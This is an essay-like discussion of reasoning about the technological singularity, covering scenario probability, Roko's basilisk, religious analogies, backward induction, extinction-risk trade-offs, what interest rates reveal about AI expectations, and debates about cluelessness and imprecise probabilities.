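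Nordmann did not object to thought experiments as such. Philosophers imagine evil demons and brains in vats, he wrote, but "do not take them seriously enough to believe them". Armin Grunwald, another German philosopher, takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as a way to explore ideas if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he doesn't count it as applied ethics.

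### Why a fuller story is less likely

A scenario writer who describes the world after a singularity is usually making a forecast, and the chances of its independent steps multiply. Even with ten steps that each have a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

So a story in which every step is very likely can still be unlikely overall. If the steps are not independent, we have to use the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, which may make the whole story considerably more likely. Chalmers stated his second and third premises in this conditional form.

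People find a story more convincing when it has more details, even though adding details can't make it more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first.

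Multiplying probabilities can also make an outcome look too unlikely, if someone divides one route to it into many steps and ignores the other routes. Chalmers listed four ways people might create AI: brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning. If each had a 30 percent chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. It would be lower if a single obstacle could block them all.

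The fairest way to test a scenario is therefore to judge its general outcome separately from its particular story. *AI 2027* could be wrong about most of its events and still be right that AI will soon speed up AI research. But the fact that this outcome could come about in many ways does not support the whole story.

### Roko's basilisk, one assumption at a time

In July 2010 a member of LessWrong who used the name Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who had failed to help create it. It could do so even after their deaths, by running perfect simulations of them. Only people who knew of the idea would be at risk. The argument is called "Roko's basilisk" after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

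Beth Singler (2016), in *Don't Read This Post*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply, which came about four hours later. He banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers real psychological harm. He added that this harm would justify the ban even if the argument was false, "which is hopefully the case". The ban lasted five years. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an online encyclopedia article, people later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or unimportant.

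The argument uses a thought experiment to make forecasts, reach a verdict about identity, and make some very specific claims about how a superintelligence would choose.

| Assumption | What someone must know to accept it |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence will exist and be able to simulate people in detail | What technology will achieve |
| It could simulate you in particular | What records of you will survive, and how well it could fill the gaps |
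| You should fear the simulation's pain as your own | Whether a copy like DigiDave is the same person |
| It would want to have existed sooner, and would accept torture as a means | Its goals |
| It would punish people even though punishment can't change the past | How it makes decisions |
| People today can foresee that it would punish them | Its goals and decisions, before it exists |
| No other superintelligence would punish people for the opposite choice | The goals of every superintelligence that might exist |

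The assumption about punishment is the strangest. The machine would already exist by the time it could punish anyone, so punishing people would use up resources without making it exist any sooner. Defenders reply that if people in 2010 could foresee that the machine would punish them, some would work harder to build it. A machine with a settled policy of punishing would then have existed sooner than one without.

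But this requires people to predict the machine's policy correctly. If they can't, its actual policy has no effect on what they do, and it gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A chess player can expect Stockfish to win because she knows its goal. Roko's readers were supposed to know both the goal of a machine that nobody had designed and an unusual feature of how it would reason. If the strong unknowability claim is true, nobody can know the goal or the reasoning, and the basilisk argument fails.

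The last assumption in the table fails for a similar reason. Say that *p* is the chance of a machine that punishes people for not helping, and *q* the chance of one that punishes them for helping, perhaps because it despises those who give in to threats. Let *H* be the harm in either case and *c* the cost of helping. To avoid punishment, it is worth helping only if

(*p* − *q*) · *H* > *c*.

If we have no reason to think one machine more likely than the other, *p* equals *q*, and the left side is zero however terrible the punishment *H* is. The argument's defenders need evidence about the machine's dispositions, which they don't have.

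### Comparisons with religion

Critics have long made the same objection to Blaise Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, because a believer who is wrong loses little and an unbeliever who is wrong may lose everything. Critics replied that there might be a different god who punishes the people Pascal's God rewards.

Singler, an anthropologist, studied the basilisk's likeness to religious arguments and did not assess its logic. Her later article, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, treats the expectation of a singularity with its own aims as "implicit religion", or religious patterns in a setting that people regard as secular. She found this striking because the community prized rationality and openly derided religion. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* also reports her comment that this "explicitly secular community" was adopting religious ideas.

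Robert Geraci made the comparison more broadly in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil had taken over the structure of Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world, including the promise of a transformed world and new bodies. Kurzweil has sometimes gone along with the comparison. He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists, according to Fisher and Severini.

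An idea's resemblance to religion may explain why it attracts people, but can't show that it is false. A doctor who promises to cure a disease also resembles a faith healer, and we tell them apart by their evidence. The comparison with religion is most useful when it leads critics to an objection they can test against the argument itself, as comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager does.

In 2012 the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors went further, arguing that belief in the singularity is a matter of faith. They compared it to belief in miracles, because both concern a momentous event that nobody has seen and that is remote in time. They said such a belief could be rational if it followed from premises that were certain or had strong enough evidence, but that belief in the singularity met neither standard. For example, they considered Chalmers's first premise uncertain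 because human minds might do things that no ordinary computer can. They did not claim that the singularity would never happen.

Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. People who plan for new technology have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming. He saw no harm in some of them having a little faith, since without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions. His critics had proposed a milestone, a machine that could write a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation, and he thought the computers of 2012 could probably do this. AI models now write programs from much vaguer instructions.

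The early steps of Chalmers's argument therefore have much more evidence behind them than they had in 2012. It is fairer to accuse people of relying on faith when they are certain of the later steps, or of what a superintelligence will do. The accusation doesn't apply to people who only say what would follow if the premises were true.

Anders Sandberg made the opposite complaint about religion, seeing the danger in declaring the later world unknowable. In comments that Broderick passed on in 1998, Sandberg wrote that many discussions end with the claim that we can't predict anything after the singularity, just as believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He thought this also made people feel helpless, as if the event were their destiny.

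Sandberg's complaint is about the claim's effect, and the claim could be true even if it is discouraging. But Danaher's comparison with theology shows a way to test whether people apply the claim consistently. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that God may permit suffering for reasons we can't understand. Their critics reply that if we know so little about God's reasons, we can't trust any other argument about what God would do, including arguments for his existence.

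The same applies to a superintelligence. Someone who says that humans can't understand its reasons can't also be confident that it would punish Roko's readers or that it would cure every disease.

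## Can one reason backwards from an outcome one cannot describe?

Someone with consistent beliefs about superintelligence still has to decide what to do now. Some of the benefits of a degree, a pension or an arms treaty may come after the date when some people expect a singularity. Evaluating such plans by backward induction means starting from how they end, which seems to require knowledge that Vinge thought nobody could have.

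### Starting from the end

Suppose a school-leaver can train for a year or take a job. If she trains, she can then join a firm or start a business. The table shows how much she values each of the first two years and the career that follows. She counts a unit of value next year as 0.96 of a unit now.

| First year | Second year | Later career | Total, seen from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train (0) | Join a firm (5) | 10 | 14.0 |
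| Train (0) | Start a business (1) | 15 | 14.8 |
| Take a job (3) | Stay in the job (3) | 8 | 13.3 |

The equation is the one for the walker choosing between the valley and the ridge, except that later value is now discounted:

*V*ₜ = max [*u*ₜ + *β* · *V*ₜ₊₁],

where *u*ₜ is what she gets in year *t*, *β* is the 0.96, and *V*ₜ₊₁ is the value of the position she will be in a year later. After training, the firm is worth 5 + 0.96 × 10 = 14.6 and the business 1 + 0.96 × 15 = 15.4, so she would start the business. Seen from now, training is therefore worth 0.96 × 15.4, or 14.8, which beats the job.

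The calculation has to start from the terminal values 10, 15 and 8, and changing them can change the answer. If all three careers were worth the same, she should take the job.

A planner with no final year can sometimes avoid specifying a terminal value by assuming that things will continue as before. For example, with a discount factor *β* of 0.96, one unit a year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 units. That assumption fails for a singularity, after which, by definition, things don't continue as before.

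### An objection built from Vinge's premises

The objection to planning past a singularity can be put like this:

1. To judge a plan by backward induction, we have to put a value on the state it ends in.
2. After a singularity our models no longer apply, so we can't put a value on any state there.
3. So we can't judge any plan that reaches a singularity.

This argument is a reconstruction from Vinge's premises, and he drew a more hopeful conclusion. In his 1993 paper, he wrote that people initiate the singularity and are free to set its initial conditions in ways "less inimical than others". He compared this to starting an avalanche, and admitted that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". This is the same difficulty, because someone who can't value the possible outcomes has no reason to choose one nudge over another.

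Both premises are too strong, though. The walker could choose the ridge without knowing the hut's exact value, and people can sometimes value a state they can't describe. They may have no idea what a good world with superintelligence would look like and still be sure it would be better than extinction.

### How much the ending counts

The further away a terminal value is, the less it affects a choice made now. With *β* at 0.96, a unit of value 50 years away counts for 0.96⁵⁰, or 0.13, while a unit five years away counts for 0.82.

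Suppose policy A produces one more unit of value a year than policy B until the singularity. Nobody knows which policy leads to the better world afterwards, but the two worlds differ in value by at most 10 units.

| Singularity arrives in | A's lead before it | Most the later difference could count | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 21.8 | 1.3 | A |
| 5 years | 4.6 | 8.2 | Unknown |

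So ignorance about the world after a singularity did little harm to planners who thought a singularity was remote, but it matters much more to people who expect one within a few years.

Not knowing when the singularity will arrive makes the world after it count for more today. If it has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 50 years, and a unit of value after it has a present value of 0.32. If it were certain to arrive in exactly 50 years, the present value would be only 0.13. The difference arises because possible early dates raise the average present value more than late ones lower it.

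Discounting does not solve the problem in two cases. Someone who thinks later people's welfare matters as much as ours will set *β* at or near 1, so distance makes little or no difference. And if the later difference could be 10,000 units, rather than at most 10 as the example assumed, it would outweigh A's lead even from 50 years away.

### What a range can settle

Suppose we know only that one plan's outcome will be worth between 40 and 60, and another's between 20 and 30. The first plan is better because its worst possible outcome beats the second's best, and we can tell this without knowing anything else about either outcome.

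A third plan might end anywhere between 0 and 100, while the first ends between 40 and 60, and the ranges alone don't determine which is better. A cautious person who compares the worst cases will prefer the first plan, a hopeful person who compares the best cases will prefer the third, and someone who compares the midpoints will find a tie at 50. Each has added a rule that the ranges don't contain, and choosing a rule is harder if there may be outcomes that nobody has thought of.

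Ranges can also make us look more ignorant than we are. Two plans might both end between 0 and 100 because they lead to the same unknown world, but one might always leave people 5 units better off. The unknown part is the same for both plans, so it cancels when we compare them, as it did for the school-leaver when all her careers were worth the same.

The objection therefore succeeds when the singularity is near, the possible values overlap, and the choice affects which of them we get. Many decisions about AI meet these conditions, but many decisions that someone might make before a singularity do not.

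### When it helps not to know the end

In some situations, knowing the end does harm. Say that two countries decide every year whether to keep a treaty or secretly break it, with these yearly payoffs:

| | Second country keeps it | Second country breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| First country keeps it | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First country breaks it | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

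This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any given year, each country does better by breaking the treaty, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. If they know which year is the last, each will break the treaty then, because the other can't retaliate afterwards. Keeping it the year before therefore can't earn any goodwill, so they will break it that year too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never cooperate.

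If they don't know when the game will end, each can promise to keep the treaty until the other breaks it, and to break it every year after that. Let *w* be the discounted chance of another round, that is, *β* times the probability that there will be one. Keeping the treaty pays 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in all. Breaking it pays 5 once and 1 a round from then on, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping it is at least as good if

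3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means *w* ≥ 0.5.

With *β* at 0.96, the probability of another round must be at least 52 percent. So if a singularity would end the game, the two countries could tolerate a chance of up to 48 percent a year that it arrives, without needing to know anything about the world after it.

The result is fragile in two ways. Breaking the treaty every year is also stable, because neither country gains by being the only one to stop. The calculation also assumes that what the countries do now won't affect their positions after the singularity. If breaking the treaty also gave a country an edge in the race to superintelligence, worth another 10 units, the temptation would be 15 instead of 5, and *w* would have to be at least 12/14, or 0.86. The countries could then tolerate a yearly chance of only about 11 percent. So they don't need to know when the singularity will happen,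 but they do need a rough idea of how much an advantage after it would be worth.

### What is infinite wealth worth?

Some growth equations predict infinite output. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on growth explosions, showed that one can still reason backwards from such an outcome. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the growth that AI might bring.

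He set the value of being dead at zero and measured everything else from there. Studies of how much people pay to avoid risks suggest that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, or roughly six times what such a person consumes in a year. The model also needs a number, *γ*, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption *c* is 1, the value of a year is

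*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*.

Life today is then worth 6, life with ten times as much consumption is worth 6.9, and life with infinite consumption is worth 7. If the only alternative were to stay at 6 forever, gambling on 7 would make sense as long as the risk of extinction was below 1 in 7, about 14 percent. Jones's limit is half that, because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring people closer to 7 anyway.

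The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that his model accepts.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth a year | AI brings infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, it hardly matters whether AI brings fast growth or infinite wealth, so a planner who accepts such a value barely needs to know how rich the later world will be. But if *γ* is 1 or less, the value of consumption has no upper limit, and in the model any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones found that unappealing, and many economists use values above 1.

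The last column shows that a planner's answer depends far more on whether people would live longer after a singularity than on how rich they would be. Halving the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If the planner also discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk in the model rises above 90 percent.

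The ceiling of 7 is extrapolated from the choices of people who have never been offered anything like infinite wealth. The floor of zero is doubtful too. Vinge wrote that "physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility", and imagined human-like minds kept as components in larger machines. If the bad outcome were worth −7 a year instead of 0, the simple gamble above would make sense only if the chance of that outcome were below 7 percent, instead of 14.

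Jones also left out the option of waiting until AI is safer, and treated a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. The model shows which facts about the world after a singularity would change the answer to whether AI should be stopped, though Jones didn't offer it as an answer to that question. Even someone who thinks that world is unknowable can use the model to see which unknowns matter.

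### From the far side to today's interest rates

Jones reasoned from a possible future to what people should do now, while others look at what investors are doing now to infer what those investors expect to happen. In an online essay of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either such AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

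They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to pay more for it. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. A higher risk of extinction acts like more impatience and raises *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31.

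The terminal value in this argument is the value of an extra dollar in the later world, which is much easier to judge than the value of that world as a whole. An extra dollar is worth little in paradise and nothing after extinction, so an investor who can't tell which is coming can still decide to save less.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one percentage point higher, real interest rates were on average about half a point higher. But growth expectations explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. To avoid outliers, the researchers also excluded from their main analysis cases where expected growth had moved by more than half a point between surveys. Applying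 the result to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating very far.

Most of the evidence on the risk of death concerns risks to individuals. For example, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is much less evidence on dangers that threaten everyone at once.

### What a low rate rules out

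Suppose that a 30-year loan would earn 2 percent a year if nobody expected anything unusual. Now suppose lenders see a chance *p* that by the end of the loan money will be worthless to them, because they are dead or already have everything they want. They will pay less for the bond in proportion, which raises its yearly return to

*r* = 1.02/(1 − *p*)^(1/30) − 1.

| Chance that money is worthless in 30 years | Real interest rate |
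|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

A low rate is therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a singularity within 30 years, but poor evidence that they dismiss it. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent. By the formula, that rate fits a chance of about 20 percent, but it also fits a chance of zero if the ordinary rate would have been 2.75 percent, and nobody can observe what the ordinary rate would have been.

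Halperin made a similarly limited claim. He thought interest rates ruled out a confident expectation of 30 percent growth in the near future, but said that growth of 5 percent, which would already be astounding, would be hard to detect from them.

His interviewer, David Beckworth, asked whether the model also implied that interest rates should be high today because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. Halperin replied that this would affect only loans lasting that long. It would therefore have no effect on the interest rate of a 30-year bond.

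All of this reveals what investors believe, which may be wrong. If nobody can know anything useful about the world after a singularity, investors can't either, but their guesses would still move bond prices.

### A future in which some people need the money

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing", although the Ramsey rule treats it as a single number. Chow and colleagues had acknowledged one version of this problem. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become. Someone who expects a treatment that adds fifty years to her life to go on sale in 2045 has a strong reason to save. In that case the prospect of fast growth might not raise interest rates, though the prospect of extinction still would.

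Real interest rates would also be hard to measure. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) argued that AI would lower some prices but not others, and that only some people would benefit. There would then be no single inflation rate to subtract from nominal rates, and different people would face different real rates.

A more damaging objection came from the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, because the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets such as shares. If all households start with the same income, and a tenth of them see it rise tenfold while the rest lose a fifth, total income rises by 72 percent. But nine households in ten expect to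 be poorer, so they want to save in safe bonds.

An investor does need to know something about the world after a singularity, because different outcomes call for different choices now. Expecting either paradise or extinction gives people a reason to save less, but expecting a rich world in which most people are poor gives most of them a reason to save more.

Bond prices have tended to move in the direction Maresca described. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

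Under a simple version of the theory behind the Ramsey rule, the average release either lowered the yearly growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points or lowered the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 percent, or about 59 percent over 30 years. That is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether such a change could be the whole explanation. If it were, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date would gain in the same proportion, since both would be worthless in the same worlds, but long-term bonds of the two kinds gained in different proportions.

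Andrews and Farboodi considered several other explanations, including Maresca's. Rich households, which save more of their income, may be getting richer. Or investors may think that AI will increase tax revenue and so make government debt safer, though the price of insurance against an American default gave little evidence of this. They could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

### The rise in rates in 2026

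Real interest rates have nevertheless gone up. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three days around each major AI release up to September 2025, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. AI news therefore does not explain the rise during that period, and news about government borrowing or monetary policy explains little of it.

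By August 2026, real borrowing costs in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked this to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. These sales would raise rates even if investors had no view about a singularity, because companies have to borrow to build data centres whether or not AI transforms the world.

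In October the ten-year rate, before subtracting inflation, reached 5.34 percent, the highest since 2002. Analysts disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the rise in long-term rates. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) blamed the American budget deficit. A JPMorgan Private Bank strategist quoted in Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) thought investors might be expecting a productivity boom. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reported that strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth.

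Two weeks later the same rate dropped to 5.10 percent, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the drop to fears that AI would hurt growth. If both good and bad news about AI can lower rates, we can learn little from the level of rates alone about what investors expect from AI.

Companies' own spending may be a better guide. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, inferred expectations from investment by the five largest American technology firms, which totaled $380 billion in 2025 and was likely to about double in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so their managers presumably expect a great deal of growth. But chips wear out and debts fall due within years, so managers can justify most of that spending without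 any view of what happens after a singularity.

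## How should people choose if they cannot foresee the outcomes?

In 1998, Bostrom raised the practical objection that the strong unknowability claim leaves us no reason to try to bring about a good singularity rather than a bad one. Anyone who accepts the claim and still works to make superintelligence safe for later generations is being inconsistent.

The objection shows that accepting the claim would have bad consequences, but the claim could still be true. In the same way, a patient may badly need a treatment that doesn't exist. Vinge himself still saw reasons to think about the later world. He called speculation about superhumans a matter of life and death if the transition is slow, and thought that scenarios could suggest which symptoms to watch for and which strategies were safest.

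Another response is to act as if we can foresee enough to choose. According to *A case for ignoring unawareness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is natural to say that if an argument leaves us no good reason to choose one action over another, we may as well assume the argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that we can foresee enough to steer the transition, and that trying to steer is then worth 50 units more than not trying. If trying made no difference in the other 90 percent, it would be worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 units more overall.

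But the strong claim is that we can't tell whether trying would help or harm, not that it would make no difference. If trying could make the outcome in those other cases anywhere from 100 better to 100 worse, the total could be anywhere from 95 better to 85 worse. So the response works only if we may count an unknown effect as zero.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined when we may ignore effects we cannot foresee. If you help someone across a road, you delay a few drivers, which may change who meets whom and which children are born for centuries. These effects may matter far more than the help does. But you have no more reason to expect good ones if you help than if you walk on, so it seems fair to assume they cancel out. Greaves called this simple cluelessness.

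She was more worried about complex cluelessness, in which we have definite reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Bed nets save children from malaria, but they also affect population and economic growth for generations, and people can argue that these effects are good or bad. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions that affect the distant future, gives the example of a pause in AI development. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe. But it might also come while models are still too different from the dangerous ones for the research to help, or it might let less careful developers catch up.

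In these examples we can at least list the possible effects. Unawareness means not having conceived of some of them. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill imagined people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. The best thing these people could have done may have been to bring forward the scientific and industrial revolutions, but they would not have thought of this and might have spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

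We can add "something else" to our list of possible outcomes and give it a probability, but we also need to give it a value. If it has a 20 percent chance and its value could be anywhere from −100 to 100, it adds anything from −20 to 20 to the total expected value. We can also be only partly aware of a possibility. Many people have thought of "a world run by superintelligence", but the phrase covers an enormous number of worlds, some wonderful and some terrible.

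### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni developed an argument from unawareness in a series of essays in 2025. He restated it in *Cluelessness* (2026), roughly as follows:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, we need grounds to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no grounds to expect that either act would come out ahead, or that the two would tie.
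3. We understand the consequences of every real pair of acts too coarsely.
4. So we are never justified in preferring one act to another for the sake of everyone affected.

An expected value is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks any single figure for it would be arbitrary here, so he uses a range. The range means that our evidence doesn't favour any one figure in it over the others, not that one of them is correct and more thought would find it.

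"Everyone affected" includes all sentient beings, anywhere and at any time. DiGiovanni accepts that we can judge acts by their effects when the scale is smaller. We can be confident that a sandwich won't kill us because we know roughly how sandwiches work and have eaten many of them. We have no such knowledge of how our acts would affect a civilisation with superintelligence, and the record of large-scale attempts to help is discouraging. Early warnings about the dangers of AI, for example, may have encouraged people to found AI companies. DiGiovanni adds that superforecasters' estimates of some AI risks differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

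DiGiovanni could be right even if the strong unknowability claim is false. We might know that nothing travels faster than light in the world after a singularity, and still not know whether a particular act today would make that world better. He also doesn't think that nothing matters, since we can still act out of honesty or compassion.

Chappell (2026) replied in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that starting a nuclear war would be worse for the world than not starting one, and that we should be more confident of this than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. A commenter objected that the survivors might build a more peaceful civilisation, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over that of someone who found this argument convincing. Chappell answered that people can raise the same doubt about any belief, including the belief that the future will resemble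 the past.

Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggested a more systematic test. He started with a clear choice, whether to press a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and showed how one might add realistic complications one at a time. This could reveal where the preference becomes arbitrary, if it ever does. Some real choices may come before that point.

### Overlapping ranges

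Suppose we can't justify an exact probability that today's safety research will apply to the first superintelligence, but our evidence rules out anything below 0.3 or above 0.7. The set of remaining probabilities is called an imprecise probability.

Option A is to fund the research directly, which is worth 100*p*. Option B is to fund the same research through an agency that wastes 5, so it is worth 100*p* − 5. If *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, A is worth between 30 and 70 and B between 25 and 65. These ranges overlap a great deal, but A is better by 5 whatever *p* is.

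Now change B to a project that pays off only if today's research does not apply, so that it is worth 100(1 − *p*).

| *p* | A | B through the agency | B as the other project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 25 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 65 | 30 |

A is now better than the other project if *p* is above 0.5 and worse if *p* is below 0.5. Under the maximality rule, we should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value at every admissible probability. So we should prefer A to the agency, but have no preference between A and the other project. Mogensen (2020) argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this rule, together with our ignorance of indirect effects, is in tension with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed.

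Having no preference between the two projects is different from finding them equally good. If someone adds 5 to A, A is better when *p* is above 0.475 but still worse when *p* is below that, so we still have no preference. If we had been sure that *p* was exactly 0.5, the options would have tied and the bonus would have made A better. In a similar example from DiGiovanni, an open letter calling for an AI pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and people who had no idea whether a pause would help may reasonably still have no idea.

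The comparison with the agency shows that we can sometimes choose without knowing *p*, but we do need to know that both options depend on it in the same way and differ in nothing else that matters. If the agency's involvement might also do up to 10 units of unforeseen good or harm, A could be anywhere from 15 units better to 5 units worse than the other option. DiGiovanni thinks real choices are nearly always like this.

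### Coin tosses and degrees

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Elliott Thornley argued that people can rule out some acts even if they accept the maximality rule. Add an option C that is certain to be worth 45. A is worse than C if *p* is below 0.45, and the other project is worse than C if *p* is above 0.55, so we can't prefer either of them to C. But suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between A and the other project. The expected value is

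0.5 × 100*p* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50,

whatever *p* is. Tossing the coin is therefore better than C at every admissible probability.

Thornley concluded that choosing an option is wrong if it isn't best at any admissible probability, and permissible if it is uniquely best at some admissible probability. A person could follow this rule by making a best guess for *p* and choosing the option with the highest expected value. Thornley admits that this is almost where the debate began.

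Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on these questions, objected that the preference for flipping the coin doesn't last once the coin has landed, because we are then left with either A or the other project, and we don't prefer either one to C. He also thought that being best under one admissible probability is a very weak reason to choose an option. For example, on one view of the risks, the best thing an employee of a relatively responsible AI company can do is stay, but on another, staying is terrible and she should leave to campaign for a pause.

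Magnus Vinding criticised the maximality rule itself, because it blocks a preference for one act over another if the second does better under even a single probability assignment. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), he proposed that one act can be better than another to a degree. One of his formulas takes the range of possible values for each act and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths. If one act is worth between 40 and 100 and another between 20 and 60, this gives (70 − 40)/(30 + 20) = 0.6 in favour of the first.

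The formula's reliability depends on the accuracy of the ends of the ranges, and DiGiovanni doubts that we can place them even roughly when judging total consequences. Clifton also pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse the formula's result.

Thornley and Vinding wrote their essays for a competition that invited people to attack DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred's *Results* (2026) reported 76 entries. Thornley won first prize, but the judges withheld the largest award, up to $50,000, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so the withheld award is not strong evidence that the replies fail.

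### Is ignorance a reason for more research?

Chappell argued that although we often can't tell which act is best, careful investigation might still lead us to a reasonable answer. He called it "wildly premature" to rule this out before anyone has tried. On this view, an apparent tie between two plans is a reason to find out more before choosing.

This sometimes works even with imprecise probabilities. Suppose that, at a cost of 5, we can learn whether today's research will apply before we choose between A and the other project. We would then pick the right project and get 100 − 5 = 95, which is better than choosing blindly at every admissible *p*. If the answer is right only a fraction *r* of the time, we can expect 100*r* − 5, which is better than both projects at every admissible *p* only if *r* is above 0.75.

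So to justify the research this way, we need some idea of how reliable it will be. DiGiovanni doubts that we have one for questions about the distant future. Researchers may answer the easier parts of a question, but we still won't know which act is better if that also depends on the harder parts. Publishing the findings can also do harm, for example by inspiring a badly designed pause.

*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* mentions a stranger difficulty called dilation, in which new information widens a range of probabilities. Suppose a friend who knows whether today's research will apply tosses a fair coin out of your sight. She tells you only that the coin landed heads if the research will apply and tails if it won't. Before she spoke, you gave heads a probability of exactly 0.5. Now that probability must equal *p*, the probability that the research will apply, which could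 be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

If research can't go on forever, people also need to know when to stop. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. We often have the relevant facts but haven't yet worked out what they imply. Chess engines have the same problem, and Stockfish's search time is based partly on how often its choice of best move has changed.

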